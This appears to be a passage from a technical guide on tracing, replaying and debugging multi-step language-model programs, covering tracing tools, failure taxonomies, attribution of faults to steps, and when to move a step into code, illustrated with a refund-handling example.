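A developer can measure the variation in her program by running the unchanged version two or three times before testing a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model. Chen encountered this variation when removing agents from the disease-ranking program to see what each contributed. The score moved by up to 2.4 points, although the removed agents only commented on the ranking and could not have changed it.

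## Recording what the program did

Most programs discard their intermediate results, so a developer who wants traces has to add code that records them. Programmers call this instrumentation.

### How a wrapper builds a trace

The usual method is to put a wrapper around each function. A wrapper is a short piece of code that runs whenever the program calls the function. It works as follows:

1. Open a span, give it a new ID and note the time.
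2. Find out which span is already open and store its ID as the parent.
3. Store the function's inputs and settings.
4. Run the function.
5. Store the output, or the error message if the function failed.
6. Note the time again, close the span and go back to the parent.

Because every span stores its parent's ID, the spans form a tree. Here is the trace of the repaired refund program on the kettle email. The first span is the root and covers the whole run, and the other three are the steps.

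| Span | Parent | Name | Kind | Input | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | handle_refund | Whole program | Email of 4 April | The letter | 2.31 s |
| 2 | 1 | look_up_order_date | Tool | Order 5127 | 3 March | 0.04 s |
| 3 | 1 | apply_30_day_rule | Code step | 3 March and 4 April | 32 days, refuse | Under 0.01 s |
| 4 | 1 | write_reply | Narrower call | "Refuse" and the customer's name | A letter refusing the refund | 2.26 s |

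The span for the letter needs extra fields because a model's output also depends on its settings. The fields include the full prompt, the model's name and version, the temperature, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped. If a letter breaks off mid-sentence, the last field will show whether the model hit its length limit.

Many programs make several model calls at once, so the wrapper has to track the open span separately for each parallel task, or it may attach a step to the wrong parent. LangSmith, LangChain's commercial tracing product, also gives each span a sorting key. LangChain's *Run (span) data format* explains that the key combines the span's start time and ID with those of every span above it. Sorting by this key places each step below its parent and in order of start time, so a viewer can draw the tree directly from the sorted list.

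In Python, a developer can usually wrap a function by adding a single line, called a decorator, above it. She can also wrap just one block of a function's code. In Langfuse, an open-source tracing system, the span closes automatically when that block ends. Langfuse sends its records in the background, so a short script should end with a command that sends any records still waiting.

Tracing systems can also record calls to popular model providers automatically, but this can leave out steps that the developer has moved into code. In the refund program, automatic recording might capture only the letter, because the date lookup and the 30-day rule are the shop's own functions. The developer has to wrap those functions herself to record them.

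Step names matter once there are many traces. Langfuse recommends naming a step after its operation, such as "write_reply", and storing the order number and the model's name in separate fields. Including the order number in the name prevents a developer from grouping all the replies together, and including the model's name breaks her saved searches when she changes models.

### Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer

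Ought built its own tool for reading traces, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), and released it as an open-source Python library with a tutorial on writing programs from many small model calls (Ought, 2022).

ICE records asynchronous functions, which can wait for something slow, such as a model's reply, while other parts of the program continue. The developer can mark individual functions or have ICE record all the top-level asynchronous functions in a file. She can also save any intermediate value. An ordinary function such as the 30-day rule gets no entry of its own unless she makes it asynchronous.

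Reppert and colleagues designed ICE for runs with hundreds or thousands of model calls. The browser window has three parts:

- A tree shows the function calls in the order they ran, and the developer can expand or collapse its branches.
- A table shows the calls with their recorded values, and she can sort and filter it.
- A detail pane shows the inputs, outputs, saved values and source code of the selected call.

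A menu lists every recorded function with its number of calls. If she selects one, its calls appear in the table and are highlighted in the tree. In the placebo program, for example, she could list all the calls that checked whether a paragraph mentioned a placebo, then sort them by answer to find the paragraphs the model had misread.

ICE's most unusual feature is that it records where each part of a prompt came from. A program usually builds a prompt by filling the gaps in a template, such as "Write to {name} about the order of {date}", with values from variables. An ordinary log contains only the finished text. ICE shows the inserted values in alternating colours, and the developer can point at one to see the code that supplied it. This makes it much easier to trace a wrong date in a long prompt to its source.

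ICE now appears to be largely dormant. The latest release in piwheels' package listing, *ought-ice*, is version 0.5.0 from February 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer*, an index record from May 2025, dates the last code change to 7 April 2025. The instructions in that record still warn that any part of the interface may change, and they list support only for Python 3.9 to 3.11. ICE remains a good model of what a trace viewer should show, but a developer starting now would be safer with a tool that has regular releases.

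### A shared format that leaves out the content

Tracing tools may store the same information under different names, which makes it hard to move traces between them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, is working on shared names for model calls, tool calls and agent steps.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires recording the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommends recording the temperature, the token counts and the model that generated the response, among other things. Prompts, model outputs, tool inputs and tool results are not recorded by default because they are often large and may contain private data.

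This default is a poor fit for debugging. When the first three-step refund program mistook the delivery date for the order date, a default trace would have shown that the first call ran, how long it took and how many tokens it used. It wouldn't have shown that the call returned "7 March", the one fact that explains the error. A developer who wants to inspect the steps has to turn on content recording.

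The names are also still changing. A review of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026) describes additions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the provider, so a search for the old name would miss newer traces. Tools built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep the old names until the developer opts in to the new ones. Two libraries in one program may therefore use different names for the same thing.

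*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on the vendor TrueFoundry's site, reports that the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026. The conventions still had "Development" status, and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Developers can already use them, but should record which version each trace follows.

### What trace viewers add

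Most current viewers show the same basic tree but use different names for its spans. LangSmith calls a span a "run", and Langfuse calls it an "observation". The differences that matter to a developer are in what she can do with the traces afterwards.

To read a long conversation without opening dozens of nested spans, she can use LangChain's "trajectory", which removes the nesting and shows each message once, in the order it first appeared. She still needs the tree to see which function made a particular call.

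She can also attach scores and labels to individual steps. If she marks a letter as unacceptable, the mark stays with the span that produced it, and she can later collect all the letters with that mark. A span from a test run can link to the example it came from. LangSmith can keep development traces separate from traces of real use, so that test emails don't distort her figures about real customers.

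Phoenix and MLflow are open-source tools that also record and display traces. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs evaluations of models and includes a viewer for the evaluation logs. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, is meant for collections of agent transcripts too large to read in full, and uses language models to search and summarise them. The makers' documentation is evidence that these products have these features, but not that developers find faults faster with them.

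### Programs that explore many possible runs

An ordinary trace records the path one run took. Some programs collect several candidate answers from a model, check them, and go back to try another when a check fails. In a flat list of calls, it can be hard to tell which attempt each check belonged to.

*A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025) describes Delphyne, an open-source Python framework for this kind of program. The developer writes a "strategy", a program with points where the model has to choose. The strategy defines a tree of possible runs, in which each answer leads to a different branch and a failed check ends a branch. A separate "policy" determines which branches to try, in what order and at what cost.

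One of their examples is a program that writes code to meet a specification. A first call proposes the code, a second proposes a proof that the code is correct, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. A rejected proof is a branch that ends below the code it was meant to verify, so its place in the tree shows which attempt it came from.

The design also lets the developer break model calls into smaller steps gradually. They can replace the call that proposes code with a smaller strategy that first writes tests and then returns only code that passes them. The rest of the program doesn't have to change, because it still receives proposed code.

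Delphyne can also turn paths through the tree into tests. A "demonstration" combines example questions and answers with the path they should follow. If the developer changes the strategy and the path no longer works, the test fails and she can repair the examples. Because the same examples help guide the model, outdated ones could mislead it without causing any visible error.

### What replay needs

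A trace can be readable but still lack something the developer needs to rerun the case. The table compares what replay requires with what a tool following OpenTelemetry's conventions records by default.

| Needed for replay | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | No |
| Exact model that replied | Yes, if available |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | Yes, if the request includes them |
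| Tool inputs and results | No |
| Outside state, such as the date and the contents of a database | No general field |

She also needs the version of her own code, including the prompt templates.

A trace should contain both the model name in the request and the exact name of the model that responded, because the requested name can later refer to a newer version. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a program requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". Even the exact name can't be used for new calls once the provider has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the one Ought used for placebos.

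The same seed makes the same output more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs can differ even at temperature 0. To hold the earlier steps fixed, the program should therefore reuse their recorded outputs instead of running them again. A cache of model replies, which ICE has, can partly do this by returning the stored reply when the program repeats a call.

Outside state is easy to overlook. Suppose a customer orders on 10 March and asks for a refund on 4 April, 25 days later, and the program correctly approves it. If the rule reads today's date from the computer's clock, a replay on 20 April will count 41 days and refuse the refund. Passing the date to the function as an input fixes this, because the wrapper then records the date and the replay can use 4 April again.

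Document searches can cause similar trouble. The conventions make recording search results optional, and a recorded result needs only an ID and a relevance score for each document. If someone edits a document afterwards, its ID will lead to text that the program never retrieved. The developer needs to save the text itself, or an unchangeable version of it.

Some tools also have effects outside the program. Replaying a step that issues a refund, for example, could pay the customer twice, so the replay should use the recorded result or a test copy of the payment system.

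### What the trace may still lack

Several kinds of information can be missing even when the developer has turned on content recording.

The record may be incomplete. The conventions allow tools to shorten long messages, and storage systems often limit the size of a field. LangSmith accepts at most 25,000 spans per trace and rejects the rest, so an agent that fails near the end of a very long run may leave no record of the failure. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A random 5% sample will miss about 19 of every 20 failures. It is better to keep every trace during development.

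The model's reasoning may also be missing. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing. The conventions have had a field for the number of reasoning tokens since version 1.41, but a developer can't recover the text from that number. Even when the text is available, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

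Other people can change the data after the program has run. If a clerk corrects an order date, a developer who later checks the database will find the right date and may blame the wrong step. If the program saved the lookup's output, she can see the original date there. Otherwise, she can sometimes work it out from the inputs of later steps.

### Storage and private data

A full trace can be much larger than the conversation it records, because each model call an agent makes usually includes the whole history so far. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2 kilobytes. The new text totals 100 kilobytes, but the recorded prompts total 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2,550 kilobytes. The developer can save space by storing each message once and having the spans refer to it, as long as she can still rebuild the exact prompts.

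OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. A program can leave it out, which is the default; store it in the spans, which suits testing before launch; or store it separately and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the third for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because a company can then show engineers timings and errors without showing them customers' emails.

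The program can also remove private details before it sends a trace anywhere, which Langfuse calls masking. This can interfere with replay. If the mask replaces every order number with "[removed]", the replayed lookup step can't find the order. Replacing each real order with its own invented one, used consistently in the trace and the test database, avoids the problem but takes more work.

The developer also has to decide how long to keep everything. LangSmith's hosted service deletes traces after 180 days but keeps any examples she has copied into a test dataset. This is useful for a held-out test set, which has to last for many versions of the program. But if the shop has promised to erase a customer's data, it has to delete any copies in the dataset as well as the original trace.

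## Reading traces and finding the step at fault

A developer who already has a theory about what is wrong with her program tends to find support for it in the traces. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, says that writing scoring criteria before looking at any data is a common mistake. Husain and Shankar teach a method that starts from the traces. They adapted it from qualitative research, where "coding" means labelling material such as interview transcripts.

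### Notes first, categories later

In open coding, someone who knows the subject reads each trace and writes free-form notes about whatever went wrong. In axial coding, that person groups similar notes into named failures and counts the traces in each group. The resulting list is called a failure taxonomy.

Suppose the developer reads the traces of the first three-step refund program, which asked a model for the order date and got 30 of 100 random emails wrong.

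| A typical note | Named failure | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| "Used the day the kettle arrived" | Delivery date taken for order date | 14 |
| "Two orders in the email, dated the wrong one" | Date of another order | 8 |
| "Decision was refuse, letter promises the money" | Letter contradicts decision | 5 |
| "Got the wrong day for 'last Tuesday'" | Relative date misread | 3 |

Three of these failures, which account for 25 of the 30 traces, come from the date step. They are still worth separating because they may need different fixes. Looking up the date in the shop's database would fix the first and last, but the program could still look up the wrong order.

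Wrong delivery dates are the most frequent failure, which is a reason to start with them. But the developer should also consider how much harm each failure does, since five letters promising money that the shop has refused may do more than eight wrong dates. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 841 errors in the traces of agents, which are programs that let a model choose its next action and call tools in a loop. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions made up 353 of the errors, but about 44% of those had little impact. Failed calls to outside services were rare, but agents often couldn't recover from them.

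Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, because one early error can cause several later ones. In the kettle case, the wrong date led to a wrong decision and then a wrong letter. If the developer counted all three, the letter step would look as faulty as the date step. With more time, she can also note any later failure that has a separate cause.

If a developer randomly picks the 30 traces that they advise reading by hand, she has a 96% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 10% of all traces. For a failure that affects 2%, the chance is only 45%, rising to 87% with 100 traces. Thirty traces are therefore enough to start a list of the common failures, but she can easily miss a rare and serious one.

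The categories will change as she reads, so a failure she names at the 25th trace may also be present in the third. Husain describes the Error Discovery skill, an add-on for AI agents that helps with this. While a person labels traces in a review app, the agent updates the categories, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and uses the labels so far to choose which traces the person should read next.

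*TraceSIR* (2026) automates more of the reading. One agent condenses each trace, a second diagnoses it, and a third writes a report covering many cases. The quality of the reports depends on the underlying models, and the current system is designed for a moderate number of cases. A reader who sees only the condensed traces can't notice anything the first agent left out.

### Borrowed categories

A developer can compare her own list with a published taxonomy. The best known for systems in which several agents work together is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from 2025. Six people read traces from seven open-source systems and derived the categories from what they read, as in open coding. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa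 of 0.88.

The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from MAST that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the mistakes of individual models. A developer who reads only the model calls would miss such problems.

But a failure that is common in failed runs may be common in successful ones too. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that MAST's developers often found verification failures in runs that succeeded. Suppose an agent skips its final check in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones. The skipped check would top the list of failures but explain very little about why runs fail. The developer can discover this only by labelling some successful traces too.

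One trace can also belong to several categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes often interact.

### The first wrong step

After choosing a group of failures, the developer has to find the step that produces them. The usual rule is to look for the first step that gives a wrong output despite a correct input. In the kettle trace, this was the date step, because the code step that wrongly approved the refund had received the wrong date.

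Working backwards may be quicker in a long trace. The annotators for *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, confirmed the final symptom, then followed it back to the earliest step that introduced the mistake.

The rule can mislead in three situations.

An early error may be harmless. Suppose an agent misspells a customer's name, finds no orders, corrects the spelling, and ten steps later issues the wrong refund. The misspelling is the first wrong step, but it didn't cause the refund error. The traces in *TRAIL* contain 5.7 errors on average, so the first is often not the one that caused the failure.

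The fault may also be something the program never did. If the shop changed its refund policy last week and the program never looked up the new one, every recorded step may be correct given its input. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied agents doing back-office work in a simulated online shop. In 17 of 33 failed runs on tasks where some of the information was in images, the agent never opened an attachment. To find such a fault, the reader has to work out what information each step needed and find the first step that ran without it.

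Finally, there may be two faults, so that correcting the first leaves the answer wrong. Ought's adherence program, discussed below, had this problem.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact definition of the step at fault. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted "to ensure correctness". If several errors are decisive, the earliest is the one at fault. This definition excludes harmless errors, but it overlooks the second of two faults because it assumes the later steps are correct, when a real program would still make the second mistake.

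*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead blames the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The two definitions can pick different steps. Suppose an agent reads an outdated policy at step 3, decides to refuse a refund at step 5 and sends the refusal at step 8. Zhang and colleagues would blame step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* would blame step 8, because the agent could still have found the current policy before sending the refusal. A developer can use both answers, since step 3 is where the program needs correcting and step 8 is a good place for a check.

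### How well people agree

People don't always choose the same step, even when they use the same definition. The *CUADebug* annotators initially agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases and on the broad type of failure in 94.6%. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in coding agents' runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78.

Annotators agree less on longer traces. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used three annotators and reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.91 on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and 0.674 on longer traces with more code. Models had suggested labels beforehand, which may have raised both figures.

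The work is also slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Models disagree more about the root cause of a failure. For *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies each named the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 (51%), two agreed on another 346, and people decided the remaining 384.

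These disagreements limit what a benchmark of steps at fault can show. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) compared six automatic methods on 294 runs that several people had labelled. The full ranking depended on whose labels were used, though the top place was more stable. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks every step that contributed to the failure instead of choosing one. For example, if an agent repeats a query that has already failed, each repetition is marked.

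### Two faults in the adherence program

Ought's baseline program for treatment adherence shows how one fault can make a second one harder to notice. Like the placebo baseline, it had a selection step that chose one paragraph and a generation step that answered from that paragraph. It scored 53%, getting about 72 of the 135 answers right and 63 wrong.

In 51 of the wrong answers, the program reported that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. Reppert and colleagues traced all 51 to the selection step, because the chosen paragraph didn't contain the answer. Often that paragraph discussed adherence in another arm of the trial.

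The program thus missed the information for all but 5 of the 56 arms that had any, so at least 67 of its 72 correct answers must have been "not mentioned", which can't be seen from the 53% score alone.

By the first-wrong-step rule, selection was at fault in all 51 cases. Ought tested the effect of perfect selection by oracle substitution, giving the same generation step the correct paragraphs. The score rose to 77%, or about 104 correct answers out of 135. Correcting all 51 cases would have raised it to 91%, or 123 correct answers.

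The net gain was therefore about 32 answers, not 51. Unless the new paragraphs turned some right answers wrong, at least 19 of the 51 were still wrong. This suggests a second fault, in the generation step, which nobody could have seen earlier because that step had never received the right text. Some of the remaining errors may also come from debatable gold answers, since judging adherence is fairly subjective.

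Perfect generation with the old paragraphs could have corrected at most the other 12 errors, because there was nothing to find in the 51 cases.

| Correct answers out of 135 | Existing generation | Perfect generation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing selection | 72 (53%) | At most 84 (62%) |
| Perfect selection | 104 (77%) | 135 (100%) |

Ought measured the values in the left column, and the values in the right column are calculated from them. Perfect generation adds at most 12 answers at first, but 31 once selection is perfect. Ought sensibly started with selection, but a developer who tested only generation at the start might have decided that it wasn't worth improving. Developers should therefore repeat the substitutions after each major repair.

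If she wants a single figure for each step, she can average the number of answers its repair corrects over the two possible orders. Repairing selection corrects 32 answers if done first and 51 if done second, for an average of 41.5. Repairing generation corrects 12 or 31, for an average of 21.5, and the two averages add up to the 63 errors. This average is called a Shapley value. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called CAR that uses Shapley values to detect steps whose effects depend on each other.

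Oracle substitution needs correct outputs for the step as well as for the final answer. Someone has to mark the right paragraphs in every paper, which may take longer than writing the gold answers did. If that is too much work, a smaller sample will give a rougher estimate.

### Changing one step and replaying the rest

To test whether a suspected step caused the failure in a single run, the developer can change that step and replay the rest of the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that reading a finished trace can't replace this test, because a reader can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

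*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one way to do it:

1. Restart the program with its original inputs.
2. At each recorded call before the suspected step, check that the new request matches the old one, and return the stored result. Stop if they don't match.
3. At the suspected step, make the change.
4. Run everything after it live.

The trace must contain everything needed for replay, and the restored run must match the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether they match as a question to settle before analyzing causes.

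Because the later steps run live, they might succeed the second time even without the change. Canale and Soulis therefore added a control, which they call a placebo. They replayed each run from the same step with the agent's original action, and subtracted its success rate:

causal repair = success rate with the changed action − success rate with the original action

They ran five continuations of each kind. When they replayed the original actions at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded although nothing had changed. A developer who edits one step, reruns the program once and sees it succeed could easily mistake a lucky run for the effect of her edit.

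In one of their cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The run took 44 steps and failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one action to replace. Seven rewrote the email at step 43 so that all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none from the original action. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five continuations from the original action did.

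So the same failure could be repaired in at least two places, nine steps apart. *TrajAudit*'s annotators also tested their labels by correcting the chosen step and resuming the agent. The study acknowledges that a successful repair shows only that the step lies on a causal path to the failure, not that it was the only cause.

Five runs of each kind are enough only when the difference is large. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.048 for five successes against one, but 0.21 for four against one. If the result is close, the developer should run more continuations or test the same change on several traces with the same failure.

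### Early benchmarks of automatic blame

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tried to get models to find the fault. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The model had to name the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Most of the systems were generated by an algorithm and ran for at most 10 steps. Magentic-One, which was built by hand, had logs of up to 130 steps.

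They tried three methods. The first gave the model the entire log at once. The second showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. The third had the model choose which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it was also given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
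|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Given the whole log, the model identified the agent at fault about half the time, but on the short logs it did worse than chance at finding the step. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the steps at fault. Using the first method to choose an agent and the second to search only that agent's steps raised accuracy on the hand-built system to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as the first method alone.

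The totals were more reliable than the individual verdicts. All three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. This could help a developer decide where to read first, even if she can't trust the verdict on any one trace.

Deshpande and colleagues set a harder task in *TRAIL*, which asks the model to find every error in a trace and classify it. Four annotators with debugging experience labeled the errors in 148 traces from agents that searched the web or repaired software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of 18% of errors in the search traces and 5% in the software traces. Length was part of the difficulty, as the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models couldn't accept a full trace as input.

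### Newer methods

Those scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from one step to the next, and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When. Every method in the comparison was still much better at identifying the agent at fault than the step.

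More complete traces make it easier to find the step at fault. Many benchmarks include only what each agent wrote, without the inputs it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that adding the missing inputs and context improved accuracy by up to 76.5%, which is another reason for a developer to turn on content recording.

She can also give the model less to work out at once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, in which a model first writes rules that a correct run should obey. The system then checks every step against the rules and passes the list of violations to a judge. In the refund program, one such rule might require the date passed to the 30-day rule to match the order record. Ordinary code can then check that requirement on every future run.

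Other methods test a suspected cause by intervening. *DoVer* (2025) splits a log into separate attempts at the task, proposes a step at fault in each, turns that proposal into an edit and replays the attempt. It then checks whether the run succeeds or at least makes more progress. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes ErrorProbe, which works backwards from the symptom and checks candidate steps by running tools, and CausalFlow, which replaces a candidate step and checks whether the failure becomes a success.

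Intervention can also produce the labels. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that the builders of Who&When Pro replayed the first part of a run exactly, inserted one error and recorded where they had put it. This gave them 12,326 labels with no dispute over which step was at fault. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves, and each run has only one inserted error.

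A crude rule, always blaming the last step, can also score well on label-based benchmarks. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 analysis by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that this rule was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

In *ReplayRCA*, a model gets credit only if its proposed action makes the run succeed more often than the control. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that small agents repeated and rarely recovered from. The 13 models received the whole run and were told that it had failed, but not why. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). The lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 32.3, but it reached 47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. No difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons,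 and 5 of the failures were not repaired by any model.

These results are much more encouraging than the early scores on Who&When, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a useful repair may come well after the first mistake. GPT-6 Astra ranked first when Canale and Soulis scored the models by how often they picked the step that the other models favoured, but eighth when they scored them by causal repair. The shop was also simulated and fully repeatable, which made exact replay much easier than it would be in a live business.

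A single diagnosis is less dependable than the average score suggests. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step both times in 74% of them. A developer who uses a model to find the fault, and perhaps repair it, can ask for several diagnoses of the same trace and replay each one with a control.

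## Choosing between code, a narrower model call and a tool

After finding the step at fault, a developer can move it into code, narrow the model call, use a tool, or keep the call and improve its input. The right choice depends mostly on why the step fails, so her notes on the traces are a better guide than a general preference for code or models.

### Seven questions about a failing step

1. Does the step receive every fact it needs? If a fact is elsewhere in the program's input, pass it in. If it lies outside both the input and what the model learned in training, like an order record or today's exchange rate, get it with a tool.
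2. Would a clearer prompt, a few worked examples or better context be enough? Trying this may take an hour, so it comes before any change of structure.
3. Can someone write the rule down so that two careful people would always apply it the same way? If so, let code apply it. If not, the step needs a model or a person.
4. Do the inputs vary only in value, or in wording too? Code can take an amount from a form field. If the amount is buried in an email, a narrower call has to extract it first.
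5. What does an error cost? An awkward sentence needs little protection, but a wrong payment justifies a check in code or a second look by a person.
6. Can anyone undo the error? If not, code should block the action until the right conditions hold.
7. How often does the step run? A week of programming is easier to justify for a step that runs a thousand times a day than for one that runs twice a month.

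She can use questions 1 to 4 to identify the kind of step she needs and questions 5 to 7 to decide how much work and checking it deserves. For the date step in the refund program, question 1 was enough because the shop's database already held the order date.

### Leaving the call whole

A model call can fail because of its input rather than because it is too broad. In Ought's adherence program, the generation step got far more answers right once it received the correct paragraphs, with no change to the step itself. Laurent and Platzer recommend starting with broad calls and refining one only when and where the program needs more control. This seems a sensible default, because every split adds a place where information can get lost.

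The wording of a prompt can also affect accuracy more than expected. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o on Game 24, a puzzle in which the player combines several numbers into an expression equal to 24. The model solved 5% of the puzzles when given a simple instruction to answer in code, and 88% when given the standard instructions from AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent programs. Under the simple instruction, its code often did little more than check a guess instead of searching through the possible combinations.

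The AutoGen instructions didn't help everywhere. The smaller GPT-4o-mini solved only 13% of the puzzles with them, and on questions about dates they lowered GPT-4o's score from 90% to 65%. A developer therefore has to retest a prompt for each step and each model. If several reasonable prompts don't fix the same failure, she should consider changing the structure.

### Code, and what breaks it

Code costs almost nothing to run and gives the same output for the same input, so the developer can test edge cases before customers encounter them and rely on the results. For the 30-day rule, she can check day 30, day 31 and a period that includes 29 February.

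Code handles only the inputs its author expected. A function that reads "03/04/2026" as 3 April will misread an American receipt dated 4 March, and it won't raise an error because 3 April is a valid date. Ought's keyword rule for placebos had the same weakness, since the word "placebo" can appear in a statement that there wasn't one.

Code is safer when it stops on inputs that don't fit. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at Alibaba that investigates crashes in an Android app and drafts a ticket for the team responsible. If the code can't match a crash to a source file, it sends the case to a person instead of asking a model to guess the team. It also doesn't draft a ticket if it finds no recent change that might have caused the crash. Qiu and colleagues credit these two checks with reducing false tickets from about 30% to 8%. The deployment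 had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

### Running code against reasoning in text

Considerable evidence shows when a model does better by writing code than by working through a problem in words. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models, which read a question, write a short program and leave the calculation to an interpreter. Asked how much of $23 is left after someone buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes code that stores these numbers, multiplies and subtracts. The interpreter then runs the code to produce the answer.

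They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning and does the arithmetic itself. Both methods used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code.

| Task | Reasoning in text | Writing code and running it |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| The same problems with large numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Questions about dates | 64.8% | 76.2% |
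| Counting objects of one kind | 73.0% | 96.7% |

Large numbers hurt the text method most. Gao and colleagues compared the model's reasoning on the ordinary and large-number versions of 25 problems and found it nearly identical in 16 of them. The model usually set up the right calculation but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

Code made the newer GPT-4o less accurate on date questions. Chen and colleagues found that it got 88% right when told to answer in text, but only 64% when told to use code. On multiplication, code raised its score from 38% to 100%. The date result doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because they supplied worked examples of suitable programs, while Chen and colleagues gave only an instruction. Still, once a model can reason about dates fairly well, making it write a new program for every question may introduce more mistakes than it removes.

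Code might help because it makes the model set out a problem more clearly, or because a computer runs it without mistakes. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* by adding an intermediate condition in which the model wrote a program and then worked through it in text. They tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks.

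| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reason in words | 17.21% |
| Write a program and work through it in text | 17.37% |
| Write the same program and run it | 48.84% |

Having the model write a program made no detectable difference to accuracy unless a computer ran the program. In 33.08% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and the model's own walk-through didn't. The reverse happened in 1.61% of cases, so running the code had a 31.47-point advantage.

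A developer can use the same comparison for a step of her own. Running code does better than using the model when

P(code is right) × P(model fails when code is right) > P(code is wrong) × P(model succeeds when code is wrong)

Code is the better choice for counting days between two clean dates because it is almost never wrong. A model can be better for extracting dates from emails. Suppose a parser fails on 20% of emails, and a model reads 95% of those correctly but misreads 2% of the other 80%. Switching from the parser to the model would correct 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of emails and introduce errors in 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%, so the model is the better choice.

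Tong and colleagues mostly tested small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, though they report that the results generally held in a smaller test of frontier models. Counting days is also much easier than most of their problems, so the gain from moving it to code will usually be smaller than 31 points.

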